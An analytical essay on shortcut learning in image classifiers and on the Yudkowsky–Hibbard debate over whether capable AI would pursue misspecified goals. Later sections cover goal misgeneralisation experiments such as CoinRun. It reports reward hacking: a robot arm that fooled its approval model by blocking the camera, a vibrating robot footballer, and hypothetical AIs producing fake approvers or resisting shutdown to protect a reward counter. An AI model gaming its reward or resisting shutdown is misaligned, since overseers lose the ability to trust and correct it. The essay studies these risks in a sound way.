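Henderson and Rothe's *Picasso* (2017) describes a program that covers one patch of a photograph after another and records how sure a network remains of its answer. They tried it on VGG16, a standard pretrained network, with an old photograph of US Army tanks. Covering a tank's treads made the network less sure of its answer, but covering the sky did not. The program can also calculate how strongly the answer depends on each pixel, and the pixels that mattered most were nearly all on the tank.

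This result is reassuring about one network and one photograph, but it doesn't test the tank story. Nobody had trained VGG16 on pictures in which tanks and clouds always appeared together, so nothing in particular about its training would have led it to rely on the sky. A proper test would be to train the network on such pictures and then show it tanks in sunshine.

### Bubbles, boats and rulers

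The best replacement for the tank story comes from the machine-learning researcher Thomas Dietterich, in a statement that *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reproduces. He wanted a classifier that could recognise 54 classes of insect. His specimens were in vials, stored in boxes sorted by class. The students he hired photographed the insects in alcohol, one box, and therefore one class, at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The classifier did surprisingly well, but a map of the pixels it relied on showed that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects. Dietterich said he was embarrassed to have made "the oldest mistake in the book", even if the tank story was apocryphal.

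The bubbles in Dietterich's images closely parallel the clouds in the tank story, since in both cases somebody photographed different classes on different days. Dietterich's account is much better evidence than the tank story because he describes his own project and admits an embarrassing mistake. But his recollection is short and omits the date, the classifier's accuracy, and how he tested it before he found the fault. In the tank story the Pentagon reported the failure, whereas Dietterich discovered his mistake by inspecting the network, which suggests that inspection can expose a shortcut without a failure in use.

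Dietterich's advice was to randomise, even when you don't know what you are controlling for. If the students had photographed the vials in random order, the bubbles, the light, the camera settings and anything else that changed from day to day would have varied independently of class. However, only people who take their own pictures can do this, and many researchers have to use pictures that others have collected.

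Branwen lists other cases. In 2017 a competitor in a contest to identify fish from photographs reported that a network already trained on ImageNet solved the task almost immediately but then failed on the organisers' own validation set. The boat in a picture could reveal the type of fish. In a 2019 comparison, an older kind of classifier recognised pictures of horses by a copyright watermark. A neural network trained on the same collection used the horses themselves, although it may have recognised aeroplanes by the sky behind them.

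Some odd-looking features may be useful. Dermatologists tend to measure a patch of skin only when it worries them, and one network for detecting skin cancer was more likely to call a growth malignant if there was a ruler in the photograph. Another gave higher probabilities of cancer when a doctor had marked the skin with purple ink. Branwen points out that the ink reflects a doctor's concern, so using it could improve diagnosis. D'Amour and colleagues treat ink as a spurious feature, because the network is supposed to help with the doctor's judgement and may be used before anyone has marked the skin. They disagree about when the network will be used, which cannot be determined from the photographs alone. Whether a feature is a shortcut or a reasonable clue depends on the network's purpose, much as clouds were the wrong answer for one of Yudkowsky's designers and the right one for the other.

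### X-rays and the hospitals they came from

Medical X-rays provide the most thorough evidence of accidental shortcuts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a neural network scores a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease higher than a randomly chosen one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

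In the Mount Sinai data 34.2 per cent of the X-rays showed signs of pneumonia, compared with 1.2 per cent in the NIH data. A rule that uses only the hospital an X-ray came from can therefore do well on a mixture of the two. If we take one X-ray with pneumonia and one without from the mixed test set, there is roughly a 73 per cent chance that the first is from Mount Sinai and the second from NIH, so the rule ranks them correctly. There is about a 25 per cent chance that both come from the same hospital, in which case the rule does no better than chance. This gives an AUC of about 0.73 + 0.25/2, or 0.86, close to the 0.861 that Zech and colleagues measured.

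They then trained a network on X-rays from both hospitals. It scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. But it did no worse in Indiana than on the X-rays from Mount Sinai alone (0.805) or NIH alone (0.733). Much of the 0.931 probably came from telling the two hospitals apart, so this shortcut inflated the test score. The comparison does not show that the shortcut made the network worse at reading X-rays.

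A further experiment separated the two effects more clearly. The researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set 5 per cent of patients had pneumonia, but the split of cases between the hospitals varied.

| Pneumonia at NIH | Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | AUC on new X-rays from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
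| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

When the hospital gave no information about the disease, the network did about equally well on the usual test and on the Indiana X-rays. As the hospital became more predictive of the disease, the network did better on the usual test and generally worse on the Indiana X-rays. In this case, the shortcut does seem to have kept the network from learning some of what it could have learned about lungs. The Indiana figures are imprecise, however, because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, and the margins of error for the best and worst results overlap.

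The team trained another network to identify the hospital each X-ray came from, and it was right for more than 99.9 per cent of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because on average nearly three-quarters of an NIH image's regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty.

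Data from a single hospital had a similar weakness. A network could perfectly distinguish Mount Sinai X-rays from the wards and those from the emergency department, where pneumonia was less common. The researchers did not notice until they looked through the images themselves that the two departments used different makes of scanner and that the emergency department's images had inverted colours.

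This work shows that networks use such information when it helps, but it does not show that shortcuts caused every drop in accuracy between hospitals. Networks trained at one hospital were less accurate at the other but not significantly less accurate in Indiana. Mount Sinai's labels also counted possible pneumonia more liberally, so a network could score lower there simply because the hospitals defined the disease differently.

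The COVID-19 pandemic made shortcuts even more likely, because researchers needed training sets quickly and some took their pictures of infected and uninfected patients from different places. In an article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021), the doctoral student Joseph Janizek called this "worst-case confounding", in which a system can learn to recognise the source of a picture and nothing about the disease. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee built a model typical of dozens of published studies, created hundreds of variants, and saw performance drop on new collections of X-rays. They reported this work in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (2021).

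In their 2020 preprint, DeGrave and colleagues also warned that testing a network at a new hospital may not expose an unwanted shortcut, because the shortcut may still work there. Zech and colleagues had earlier given an example. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show tubes. A network that relies on the tube could do well at any hospital that follows this practice, but it would miss patients who have not yet been treated, and they most need the diagnosis. This extends Yudkowsky's second premise, because even a test set from a different source can fail to separate two rules if both sources share the practice that makes the rules agree.

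Researchers can sometimes remove a shortcut they have identified. X-rays pass through some patients from front to back and through others from back to front, and a network may use the direction as a clue to how ill a patient is. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a method for training a network to ignore the direction. The resulting network did better than an ordinary one on X-rays from an outside hospital. But the researchers had to know which feature to remove, and people can easily overlook one, as the scanners at Mount Sinai show.

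### The Air Force's missile detector

A newer military story has a named source, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer. In 2021 he described a test of an experimental target-recognition program, and Defense One reported his remarks in *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slanting angle, then from another that looked almost straight down for several missiles. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90 per cent confident in its answers.

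This confirms only part of what people say about the case. The 90 per cent was the program's estimate of its own confidence, and Simpson did not say that the Air Force had measured or believed such an accuracy. He said the program had been trained on the wrong data, but did not name a feature it had used instead of missiles. The change of angle and sensor is a distribution shift, which could have ruined the performance even of a program that had learned to recognise missiles. One also cannot say whether 25 per cent was better than guessing without knowing how many possible answers there were. The story has already changed a little in the retelling. Military Times later wrote that the program had scored 25 per cent "in real conditions", although Simpson was describing a test.

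### How much accuracy classifiers lose

In the tank story, the Army's network fell from a perfect score to chance, but most measured losses are smaller. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) compared popular image datasets by training classifiers on one and testing them on another. Branwen's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* reports that a classifier that scored 57 per cent on cars in ImageNet scored 36 per cent on cars in PASCAL. Branwen notes that no pairing brought performance close to zero, so the classifiers had learned something about cars that carried over. They were support vector machines, an older method than the deep networks that soon came to dominate image recognition. For deep networks, Branwen cites several studies from 2017 to 2020 that found only small losses on newly collected test sets, and the networks that did best on the old sets generally did best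 on the new ones too.

Other classifiers have done much worse. *Systematic investigation into generalization of COVID-19 CT deep learning models* (2021) cites one that looked for COVID-19 in CT scans, which are detailed cross-sectional X-rays, and lost more than 30 points when tested on a different collection. In a more recent and less dramatic example, *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) tested a COVID-19 network on two sets of chest X-rays from the same institution, one of which ran almost a year later than the other.

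| Task | Familiar source | New source |
|---|---|---|
| Tanks, in the story | 100% | about 50% |
| Cars, as Branwen reports from Torralba and Efros | 57% | 36% |
| Christian or atheist texts, Ribeiro and colleagues | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| COVID-19 in CT scans | 87.7% | 56.2% |
| Pneumonia in X-rays from two hospitals, Zech and colleagues | AUC 0.931 | AUC 0.815 |
| COVID-19 in X-rays, Shenouda and colleagues | AUC 0.76 | AUC 0.67 |

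Partial losses are evidently more common than a fall to chance, but the classifier for religious texts fell almost to chance. So did the CT classifier, if about half of its new scans showed the disease. These figures are a poor measure of the damage from shortcuts alone, since they include the effects of different cameras, patients and labels. They also leave out any shortcut that still worked at the new source.

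A partial loss of accuracy can be harder to notice than a collapse. In the tank story, the Pentagon could see at once that a detector working at chance was useless. A hospital whose network is right somewhat less often than promised may attribute the errors to difficult patients, unless somebody keeps careful records of them.

### What pretraining, augmentation and heat maps change

Branwen's doubt that a modern network would repeat the Army's mistake rests partly on data augmentation, the practice of adding altered copies of the training pictures. If the Army's researchers had included a lightened and a darkened copy of every photograph, the training set would have contained both bright and dim tanks, and no rule based on overall brightness could have fitted it. Augmentation supplies some of the missing kinds of photograph, but it only deals with features that somebody thought to vary. Lightening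 a picture of a tank under cloud doesn't give the tank a shadow or turn the sky blue, so a network could still rely on those differences.

Pretraining on a large, varied collection helps for a different reason. A trick such as measuring brightness can't sort a million pictures into 1,000 categories, so the network has to learn about edges and shapes, and Branwen expects it to go on using them. The stress tests partly support him. BiT, a much larger network with much more pretraining, lost far less than ResNet-50 on four of the five, though only slightly less on pictures with altered brightness. But Zech and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet, and it still relied on differences between hospitals, just as the fish classifier relied on boats. A bias towards shapes helps against a shortcut like brightness, but it may not help when the shortcut is an object with a shape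 of its own, such as a boat or a metal token.

Heat maps, which mark the parts of a picture that most affect the answer, have the best record of exposing shortcuts. One revealed Dietterich's bubbles, and similar explanations more than doubled the number of students who thought of the snow. They work well when the shortcut is in a different place from the object. They would have helped less with the X-rays, because most regions of the image, not just the corners, contained signs of the hospital. A heat map centred on the lungs could mean that the network had detected pneumonia there or had identified the scanner from the texture of the picture. Zech and colleagues called such methods inexact.

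Branwen suggests the stricter check of having the network mark the pixels that belong to the tank. A network that only measured brightness could do no better than guess. This test works well for objects with an outline but is harder to apply to a disease that doctors diagnose partly from the patient's history.

### A major concern or an exaggerated one

Branwen thinks that the tank story exaggerates a real problem, while Yudkowsky's footnote calls such failures a major real-world consideration. The evidence supports the footnote fairly well. Dietterich made the same mistake despite knowing the story, and Ribeiro and colleagues say that many researchers had unwittingly published classifiers of religious texts that would not generalize to other data. D'Amour and colleagues found meaningful differences between copies of a model that performed equally well, in every application they examined.

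Branwen's evidence instead concerns how often a system turns out to be useless after people have started relying on it. He points out that people routinely apply image networks in new settings with considerable success. He also says that ordinary held-out sets caught most of the faults on his own list, so many of them arguably don't match the tank story. The two views are compatible because, if testing works, biased data can be a major concern for the people who test networks and still rarely cause disaster afterwards.

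The known harms also fit Branwen's view. Zech and colleagues simulated a screening programme and did not treat anyone, and the Air Force's programme was experimental. At least one of the faulty COVID-19 models reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether doctors used it for patients. In Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI Models Rely on Shortcuts That Could Lead to Misdiagnosis*, DeGrave said that clinical use of such models was probably "rare or nonexistent", partly because hospitals had laboratory tests and feared being sued. Google's photo app failed more clearly in public use in 2015, when it labelled Black people as gorillas. Branwen suspects biased data or a badly chosen training objective, but Google never explained the cause.

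These cases do not establish how often image classifiers learn the wrong rule. People favor striking examples, and they can list only the shortcuts someone has discovered, although the undiscovered ones matter most to an argument about silent divergence. Zech and colleagues came closer to a fair count by reporting all five of their comparisons between hospitals, three of which showed a significant loss of accuracy. But five comparisons for one disease are a small sample, and they measure lost accuracy whatever its cause. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to take a representative sample of finished classifiers, test each on data from new sources and trace the reasons for its errors. None of these studies did that, and none covers the vision and medical models of 2025 and 2026, so they do not establish the present rate.

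## The dispute over whether a capable system would make the mistake

The hospital neural networks that relied on signs of which scanner was used had no other knowledge to correct that mistake. Some critics thought that a machine able to threaten humanity would know too much about people to confuse smiley faces with happiness. Bill Hibbard, whose plan Yudkowsky had attacked with the tank story, made this argument for longer than the other critics.

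### Mannequins before tanks

Yudkowsky and Hibbard were already arguing about this in May 2003, three years before Yudkowsky circulated his chapter. Yudkowsky considered an AI that experts on human behaviour had trained to value happiness as it appears in faces, voices and body language. He objected that a euphoric drug or quintillions of tiny manufactured mannequins would satisfy it. In a passage that Hibbard quoted on 30 May, Yudkowsky added that the AI would appear to work as long as it could not replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose if it tried. His objection contains the substance of premises 5 and 6 but does not mention tanks.

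Hibbard replied that an intelligent system uses a model of the world to predict how its behaviour will affect what it values in the long run. Such a model would connect human happiness with family life, freedom, friends and meaningful work, and unhappiness with loneliness, hunger and drug addiction. He compared this with a baby, whose simple liking for warmth, milk and smiles grows into a rich attachment to its mother. He said the sound of happiness in his wife's voice moved him, but his model of the world had never led him to consider replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

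These examples show that a learner can start with simple rewards and end up with rich values. But the babies and husbands in them have human brains, and the dispute is about whether a machine would develop the same way. Even people do not always develop that way, as the drug addiction on Hibbard's own list shows.

Hibbard's reply also pointed out a drawback of Yudkowsky's objection. The objection would count against any definition of value based on what a machine can observe, so designers who accept it may be left with undefined words. Hibbard thought such words gave a loophole to anyone who wanted to evade safety rules.

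### The letters of June 2006

On 5 June 2006 Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's draft chapter conflated Hibbard's plan with the Army's neural network. He also objected that the chapter assumed an incompetent version of the plan, arguing that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions more accurately than people do. Finally, he said the chapter criticised an idea he had since replaced.

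The first complaint is that Yudkowsky confused reinforcement learning with one algorithm, the feed-forward neural network. In reinforcement learning, a system receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to get more of them. Hibbard made the complaint in his public summary of the dispute, where he described reinforcement learning as a framework that separates a machine's motives from its means of achieving them. The framework is very broad, and Hibbard later gave the examples of evolution, where survival rewards useful mutations, and science, where successful predictions reward theories.

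Yudkowsky replied to Hibbard on 6 June that anyone can appeal to an unspecified algorithm that doesn't have the problem, but that Hibbard had not produced one. He wrote that by Hibbard's standard, he himself could claim that Friendly AI needs only a computer program and dismiss the question of which program as an implementation issue.

Hibbard and Yudkowsky each had a point. Underdetermination affects anything that learns from a limited set of examples, so Hibbard could not escape it by calling his method a framework. But the rule a system learns depends on its algorithm, and Hibbard's framework, which was broad enough to include evolution, did not specify one. Without an algorithm, neither man could show whether the machine would learn the right rule.

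On the second complaint, Yudkowsky asked why the mistake looked so stupid. He thought people judge how stupid a result is by how far it is from what they want, an error he said he had made for some years. In his 2008 post he added that people overlook how complicated a concept like "smile" is because they use their values to settle odd cases without noticing. This may explain Hibbard's confidence without showing that he was wrong.

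As evidence, Hibbard pointed to face-recognition systems that could already pick out individuals in surveillance video. These systems were accurate on the faces that cameras normally record, but Yudkowsky was worried about objects that a powerful AI might make. After 2006, researchers found that adversarial examples could fool accurate image networks. This supports Yudkowsky's view of how recognisers can fail, though it does not show that a superintelligence would have a recogniser with this weakness.

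On 7 June Hibbard asked Yudkowsky whether he was predicting that reinforcement learning could not produce intelligence, or that it could but the resulting machine would not be friendly. Hibbard considered the Army's network a plain failure of intelligence. He argued that the smiley-face scenario assumed a generally intelligent machine with an absurdly unintelligent recogniser, and in his public summary he called these assumptions contradictory.

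The charge of contradiction fails for the plan that Yudkowsky quoted, because hard-wiring what "relatively simple machines" have learned can naturally produce a brilliant machine with a crude recogniser. The charge is stronger for Hibbard's later design, in which the recogniser keeps learning, so his complaint about the choice of quotation concerned the substance of the dispute as well as courtesy.

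Hibbard also asked for a harder test. If Yudkowsky could not prove his claim in general, he should show how a superintelligence would fail under six conditions:

- It recognises people and their emotions as accurately as any human, and keeps relearning this as people change.
- It counts the dead as maximally unhappy.
- It combines people's happiness in a way, such as averaging, that gives it no reason simply to change their number.
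- It gives unhappiness more weight than happiness.
- It has a model of what makes each person happy in the long term.
- It has a model of how people affect one another's happiness.

The condition about the dead keeps a machine from raising average happiness by killing unhappy people. If three people have happiness scores of 9, 9 and 1, the average is about 6.3, and killing the third would raise it to 9. If the dead person still counts, with a score of 0, the killing lowers the average to 6.

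Robin Lee Powell, another member of the SL4 mailing list, suggested that such a machine could find people's pleasure centres and leave them switched on. On 8 June Hibbard replied that most people would not call this long-term life satisfaction, and that the machine would share their judgement. He said people associate such satisfaction with activity, love, meaningful work and curious conversation. Powell said he cared about what people say they want, whereas Hibbard's machine would care only about making them happy. Hibbard thought what people say is an important part of how they express their emotions, so the machine would take it into account.

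Hibbard's answer works if the machine already classifies happiness as people do, which is his first condition. Yudkowsky would not accept that condition without an explanation of how to meet it. Writing to Hibbard on 12 June, he compared the six conditions to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. He said he was predicting a failure of friendliness, and used his example of the two designers to explain why a machine that can tell two pictures apart may still not sort them as its designers want.

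In the last letter, on 15 June, Hibbard accepted that "classify in the same way humans do" was better wording than his own. He argued that the information Yudkowsky said was missing could come from people themselves, who agree about categories well enough to understand one another. He thought an intelligent machine would learn to agree with them if it were rewarded for doing so. Some cases would remain ambiguous, he wrote, but people are nearly unanimous that a molecular smiley face is not a human.

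With that "if", Hibbard conceded an important part of Yudkowsky's argument, because it means that the reward, and not intelligence alone, directs the machine towards human categories. He didn't present it as a concession. He said the whole disagreement came down to whether reinforcement learning is adequate for intelligence, and that if it isn't, the machine would be no threat. Yudkowsky did think it inadequate, but he had set that question aside. They were addressing different questions, since a machine could be highly intelligent and still have a badly specified reward. They needed to settle whether engineers can specify a reward for human agreement that the machine can get only through real human agreement.

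### Human agreement as the reward

In his 2004 revision, Hibbard tried to do this by using people's agreement to keep training the recogniser and their happiness to reward the machine's behaviour. He thought a fixed recogniser would be unsafe in a world that intelligent machines were changing. People might even take other physical forms, and the machine would still need to recognise them as people.

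The new design differs from the 2001 plan in a relevant way, although Yudkowsky saw no such difference. In the old design, people could not correct the recogniser after engineers had hard-wired it. With the new one, people could say that the first molecular smiley face was not a person, and the recogniser could learn from their answer. This helps with cases that nobody imagined during development, provided that people see them in time.

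Yudkowsky's counterexample to the new design was a tiny molecular speaker that says "Yes! Good job!" A machine might count these speakers as agreement, just as the old one might count molecular smiley faces as smiles. In a variant in the 2008 post, the AI mass-produces things that, by its own standards, resemble programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" about hydrogen atoms. Hydrogen atoms are easy to make, so the AI would save effort on both the imitation programmers and the thing they approve.

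Hibbard did not answer the point about speakers directly. He repeated that he had never proposed neural networks, and he relied on the human consensus about who is human. But in his design the recogniser determines whose agreement counts, and that agreement then trains the recogniser. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it learns by simple majority vote and recognises 1,000 people, who all deny that talking speakers are human. While only these people count, it correctly learns that speakers are not human. If an error then admits 1,001 speakers that always say they are human, the speakers win the vote and the recogniser learns that they are people. If the speakers also counted as happy, the process that learns behaviour would be rewarded for making more of them. The design can therefore correct small errors, but it may entrench large ones.

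A later experiment gives Yudkowsky's objection some support. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* describes a simulated robot arm from 2017 that got its reward from a second network trained to predict human evaluations. The arm learned to stop between the camera and its target, where it looked as if it had reached the target. A system far too weak to build anything like a molecular speaker had thus won approval without completing its task. But the researchers found the fault, and the case does not show that a machine with a better model of human judgement would behave the same way.

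Readers of Yudkowsky's post later argued about whether an AI should be able to revise its aim. One thought that designers cause the problem by isolating the aim from the AI's growing intelligence, since a moral sense that could develop would improve along with the AI's other abilities. Another replied that an AI free to redefine "happy" would find it easiest to define it as a steadily rising counter. The first reader answered that such an AI would only satisfy itself and would not destroy the world. That seems too confident, because the AI might still seek resources to keep its counter rising and try to stop people from switching it off.

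### Knowing what people want and pursuing it

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, agreed with Hibbard in a comment on the same post that a superintelligence would not mistake smiling faces for happy people by accident. He thought that intelligence requires deep and reliable abstractions. But he also agreed with Yudkowsky that such a system could still be dangerous. It might fill the world with happy faces if that was its goal, and he considered this goal too shallow to reflect what its designers intended.

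Rob Bensinger, who wrote *The genie knows, but doesn't care*, replied in a comment to a defender of Legg that the decisive mistake might come before an AI is highly capable. An AI could be clever enough to program more intelligent successors, yet too limited to understand human values. If its makers had not solved the problem of giving it the right aims by then, it might be too late. This brings the argument closer to the tank story, because the AI that sets its successors' aims is still a poor judge of what people mean. The argument also requires an AI that is very good at programming and poor at understanding people, and neither the story nor the comment gives evidence that this is likely.

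Hibbard resumed the argument in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, in *Muehlhauser Hibbard dialogue on AGI*. Hibbard maintained that any machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity could learn human values. Muehlhauser agreed that it probably could, but wrote that "capability does not imply motivation". He likened getting the first superintelligence to learn and pursue human values to making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant. This is another counting argument, so it does not show which goals engineers are likely to produce.

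Hibbard thought that nobody could write human values down as rules, but that machines could learn them statistically. He compared this to language software, which had improved when programs learned from large amounts of text instead of linguists' rules. He added that a range of imperfect ways to combine people's values should still lead a machine to avoid human extinction, because every reasonable person gives extinction the lowest possible value.

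Muehlhauser objected that many people think some fates are worse than death, that some philosophers would prefer a painless extinction, and that designers would still have to specify what counts as a human. The last objection applies most directly to Hibbard's plan, because a machine with the wrong definition of "human" could classify humanity as flourishing after everyone had died. Hibbard worried less about this than about AI that served a rich and powerful minority, but he granted that badly specified aims would bring serious risks and said he had no proof of a solution.

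*Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* criticized a "strange definition of 'intelligence'" in Muehlhauser's reasoning, then returned to the dispute under the heading "The Smiley Tiling Berserker". The dispute is partly about what "intelligence" means. A brilliant machine that makes smiley faces is a contradiction if intelligence includes judging well what is worth doing, but not if it means skill at achieving whatever aim one has. Choosing a definition does not determine which kind of machine engineers will build.

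In a later book, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), Hibbard moved further towards Yudkowsky's view of the danger. He listed an affiliation with Yudkowsky's institute and placed Yudkowsky "at the forefront" of warnings about AI that follows simple instructions harmfully. He also treated the possibility that an AI will corrupt the source of its reward as a real technical problem. As a remedy, he proposed that the AI evaluate the world at one time from the viewpoint of people at a different time. An AI could not then gain by switching on everyone's pleasure centres if the people whose judgement counted had lived before it did so.

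He still expected machines to learn human values statistically. He also doubted that anyone could easily prove an AI to be ethical, and suggested estimating the probability of failure and minimizing it. By then he and Yudkowsky disagreed less about whether the danger was real than about how designers should deal with it.

### Colin Allen's objections

In a 2012 comment on Yudkowsky's reprinted chapter, Colin Allen complained that the tank story "hardly enlightens" and treated the matter as an engineering question. He compared the chapter's advice to a stockbroker's "buy low, sell high", which is hard to dispute and impossible to use. Engineers start with existing designs and repeatedly test and refine them. Allen noted that the chapter cited nothing published after 2004, although newer work proposed specific designs for well-behaved machines, and he wanted to know whether Yudkowsky thought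 any of that work was on the right track.

The lack of practical advice affects none of the six premises, since a warning can be correct without offering a remedy. Allen's description of engineering is relevant to premises 2 and 4. A held-out set from the original source may hide a fault, but engineers who keep trying a system in new conditions expose it to many distribution shifts, any of which may reveal the fault.

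Allen's complaint about the leap to superintelligence concerns premise 5 and, through it, premise 6. He argued that the risks depend on the route to superintelligence. A superhuman AI that developed from self-driving cars might have different faults from one that developed from military robots, and a system that reasons explicitly might fail differently from one that has learned its behaviour implicitly. Yudkowsky argued for sudden growth without specifying what kind of system would grow.

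Springer printed no reply from Yudkowsky with the comment. Muehlhauser came closest to answering on practical advice when he told Hibbard in the same year that a few creative proposals existed but were still at an early stage and had major difficulties.

Allen thought that a warning against relying on backpropagation would hardly be news, yet within a few years engineers were using it to train most leading AI systems. A general problem with learning from examples was therefore more relevant to how AI actually developed than he supposed.

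### Biased data and wrong objectives

Branwen objects that the tank story draws attention to the wrong danger. He considers biased data a lesser problem than wrong objectives, and a largely self-limiting one. Collecting more data does not cure a wrong objective. In *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* he cites a robot footballer whose makers rewarded it for touching the ball. It learned to vibrate against the ball as fast as it could, and a more capable robot would presumably have vibrated faster.

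A simple calculation shows why greater ability can make a wrong objective more harmful. Suppose a small share p of an AI's possible plans would fool its happiness recogniser, and these plans score higher than all the others, so the AI will choose one if it finds one. If the AI considers n plans at random, the chance that it finds at least one such plan is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which rises with n.

| Share of plans that fool the recogniser | 1,000 plans considered | 1 million plans | 1 billion plans |
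|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 63% |

Hibbard expected recognisers to improve as AI did, which would move the machine down the table. But a more capable AI also considers more plans, which moves it to the right. If the recogniser makes a thousand times fewer errors but the search is a thousand times larger, the machine is no safer. The numbers are invented and real plans are not random, so the table cannot be used to predict whether recognisers or searches will improve faster. It does show that a recogniser could be more accurate than humans on ordinary cases and still be unsafe as the target of a very large search.

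Branwen's two dangers are also less separate than he suggests. Under Hibbard's 2001 plan, biased examples would produce a faulty recogniser, which engineers would then make the objective of a more powerful machine. This would turn an error that Branwen considers self-limiting into the kind he fears.

To correct a mistake, somebody has to notice it, supply the right label and be able to retrain the system. The Army's researchers and the people who ran the robot footballer could do all of this. Hibbard's 2001 plan deliberately rules out retraining. His 2004 revision restores it, but depends on real people still being able to see what the machine is doing and outvote its mistakes. If premise 6 is true, a powerful AI could prevent any of these steps.

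Taken alone, the tank story illustrates the lesser danger. The network has no goals, its errors do little harm, and its owners can retrain it with better photographs. The story better illustrates one way a powerful machine could acquire a wrong objective, if someone uses the learned rule as the machine's aim. It cannot illustrate the case that worries Branwen most, in which the data are perfect but the designers have chosen the wrong thing to reward.

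## Tests on agents and language models

The Army's network only sorted pictures, so the tank story, even if true, could not show how a machine comes to have the wrong goal. Experiments on game-playing agents and language models provide more direct evidence on that question. Some support Yudkowsky's argument, and others are his critics' best evidence.

### A game agent that ran past the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent to play CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game. The agent is a neural network that chooses moves based on the pixels on the screen. It starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which gives a reward of 10 and is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so the agent can't rely on a memorised route.

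During training the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, against a wall. The researchers then moved it to random places the agent could reach. The agent still made its way competently to the end but generally ignored the coin. Agents trained from different random seeds did the same.

This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues an aim its designers did not intend. The designers had rewarded exactly what they wanted, but going right earned the same reward as getting the coin on every training level, just as detecting clouds earned the same score as detecting tanks on all 200 photographs in the story. Training produced the rule that was apparently easier to learn.

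The CoinRun result fits Yudkowsky's argument better than the tank story does, because the agent stays capable when conditions change but no longer pursues the intended goal. In the tank story, the Pentagon saw only wrong answers. Langosco and colleagues note that skill and aim are hard to separate in supervised learning, though one could say that the Army's network was still good at detecting clouds. In CoinRun, the agent visibly dodges the enemies and then runs past the coin. The difference matters for premise 6, about resistance to correction, because an agent that keeps its skills can use them to pursue the wrong goal.

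A later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), reports that a similar agent, trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, still got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels when the coin was moved. This was only slightly more than the 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. An agent can hit many coins by accident on its way across a level. The paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava and at not getting stuck.

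Langosco and colleagues found the same type of failure in other games.

| Game | What earned the reward | What went with it in training | What the agent pursued when they came apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Reaching a coin | The right-hand end of the level | The right-hand end |
| Maze with cheese | Reaching the cheese | The upper right corner | The upper right corner |
| Maze with a yellow line | Reaching the line | Its colour and its shape | A yellow gem instead of a red line, 89% of the time (102 cases) |
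| Keys and chests | Opening chests | Collecting keys, which were scarce | All the keys, including ones it didn't need |

The yellow line test is the closest of these to Yudkowsky's example of the two designers. The training reward did not favour colour over shape, so the agent's preference for yellow came from its inductive bias. Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what its designers wanted, since it did well if they wanted yellow things.

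The researchers made the end wall permeable to test whether the CoinRun agent had learned to go right or to head for the wall next to the coin. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going right. But the critic, the part of the system that estimates future reward during training, gave its highest estimates just before the wall, so the same training had produced different wrong rules in two parts of one system.

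They also proposed a formal test of whether a system is pursuing a goal. It compares how probable the system's path would be if it were seeking some goal with how probable the path would be if it were following a fixed rule without one. They tried the test on a small grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that the system was seeking a goal when its path led efficiently to the goal's old position, and 0.07 when the system got stuck. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun itself the evidence comes from watching what the agent does.

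### How easily more varied training fixed it

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of CoinRun's training levels, the agent became much better at pursuing it. If an agent that ignored coins hit about half of the randomly placed ones by accident, it would lose only about 1 per cent of its reward in such a training set, yet even that small difference had a large effect on what the agent learned. Rohin Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins placed anywhere in the rightmost 20 per cent of the level could later find them anywhere in the level.

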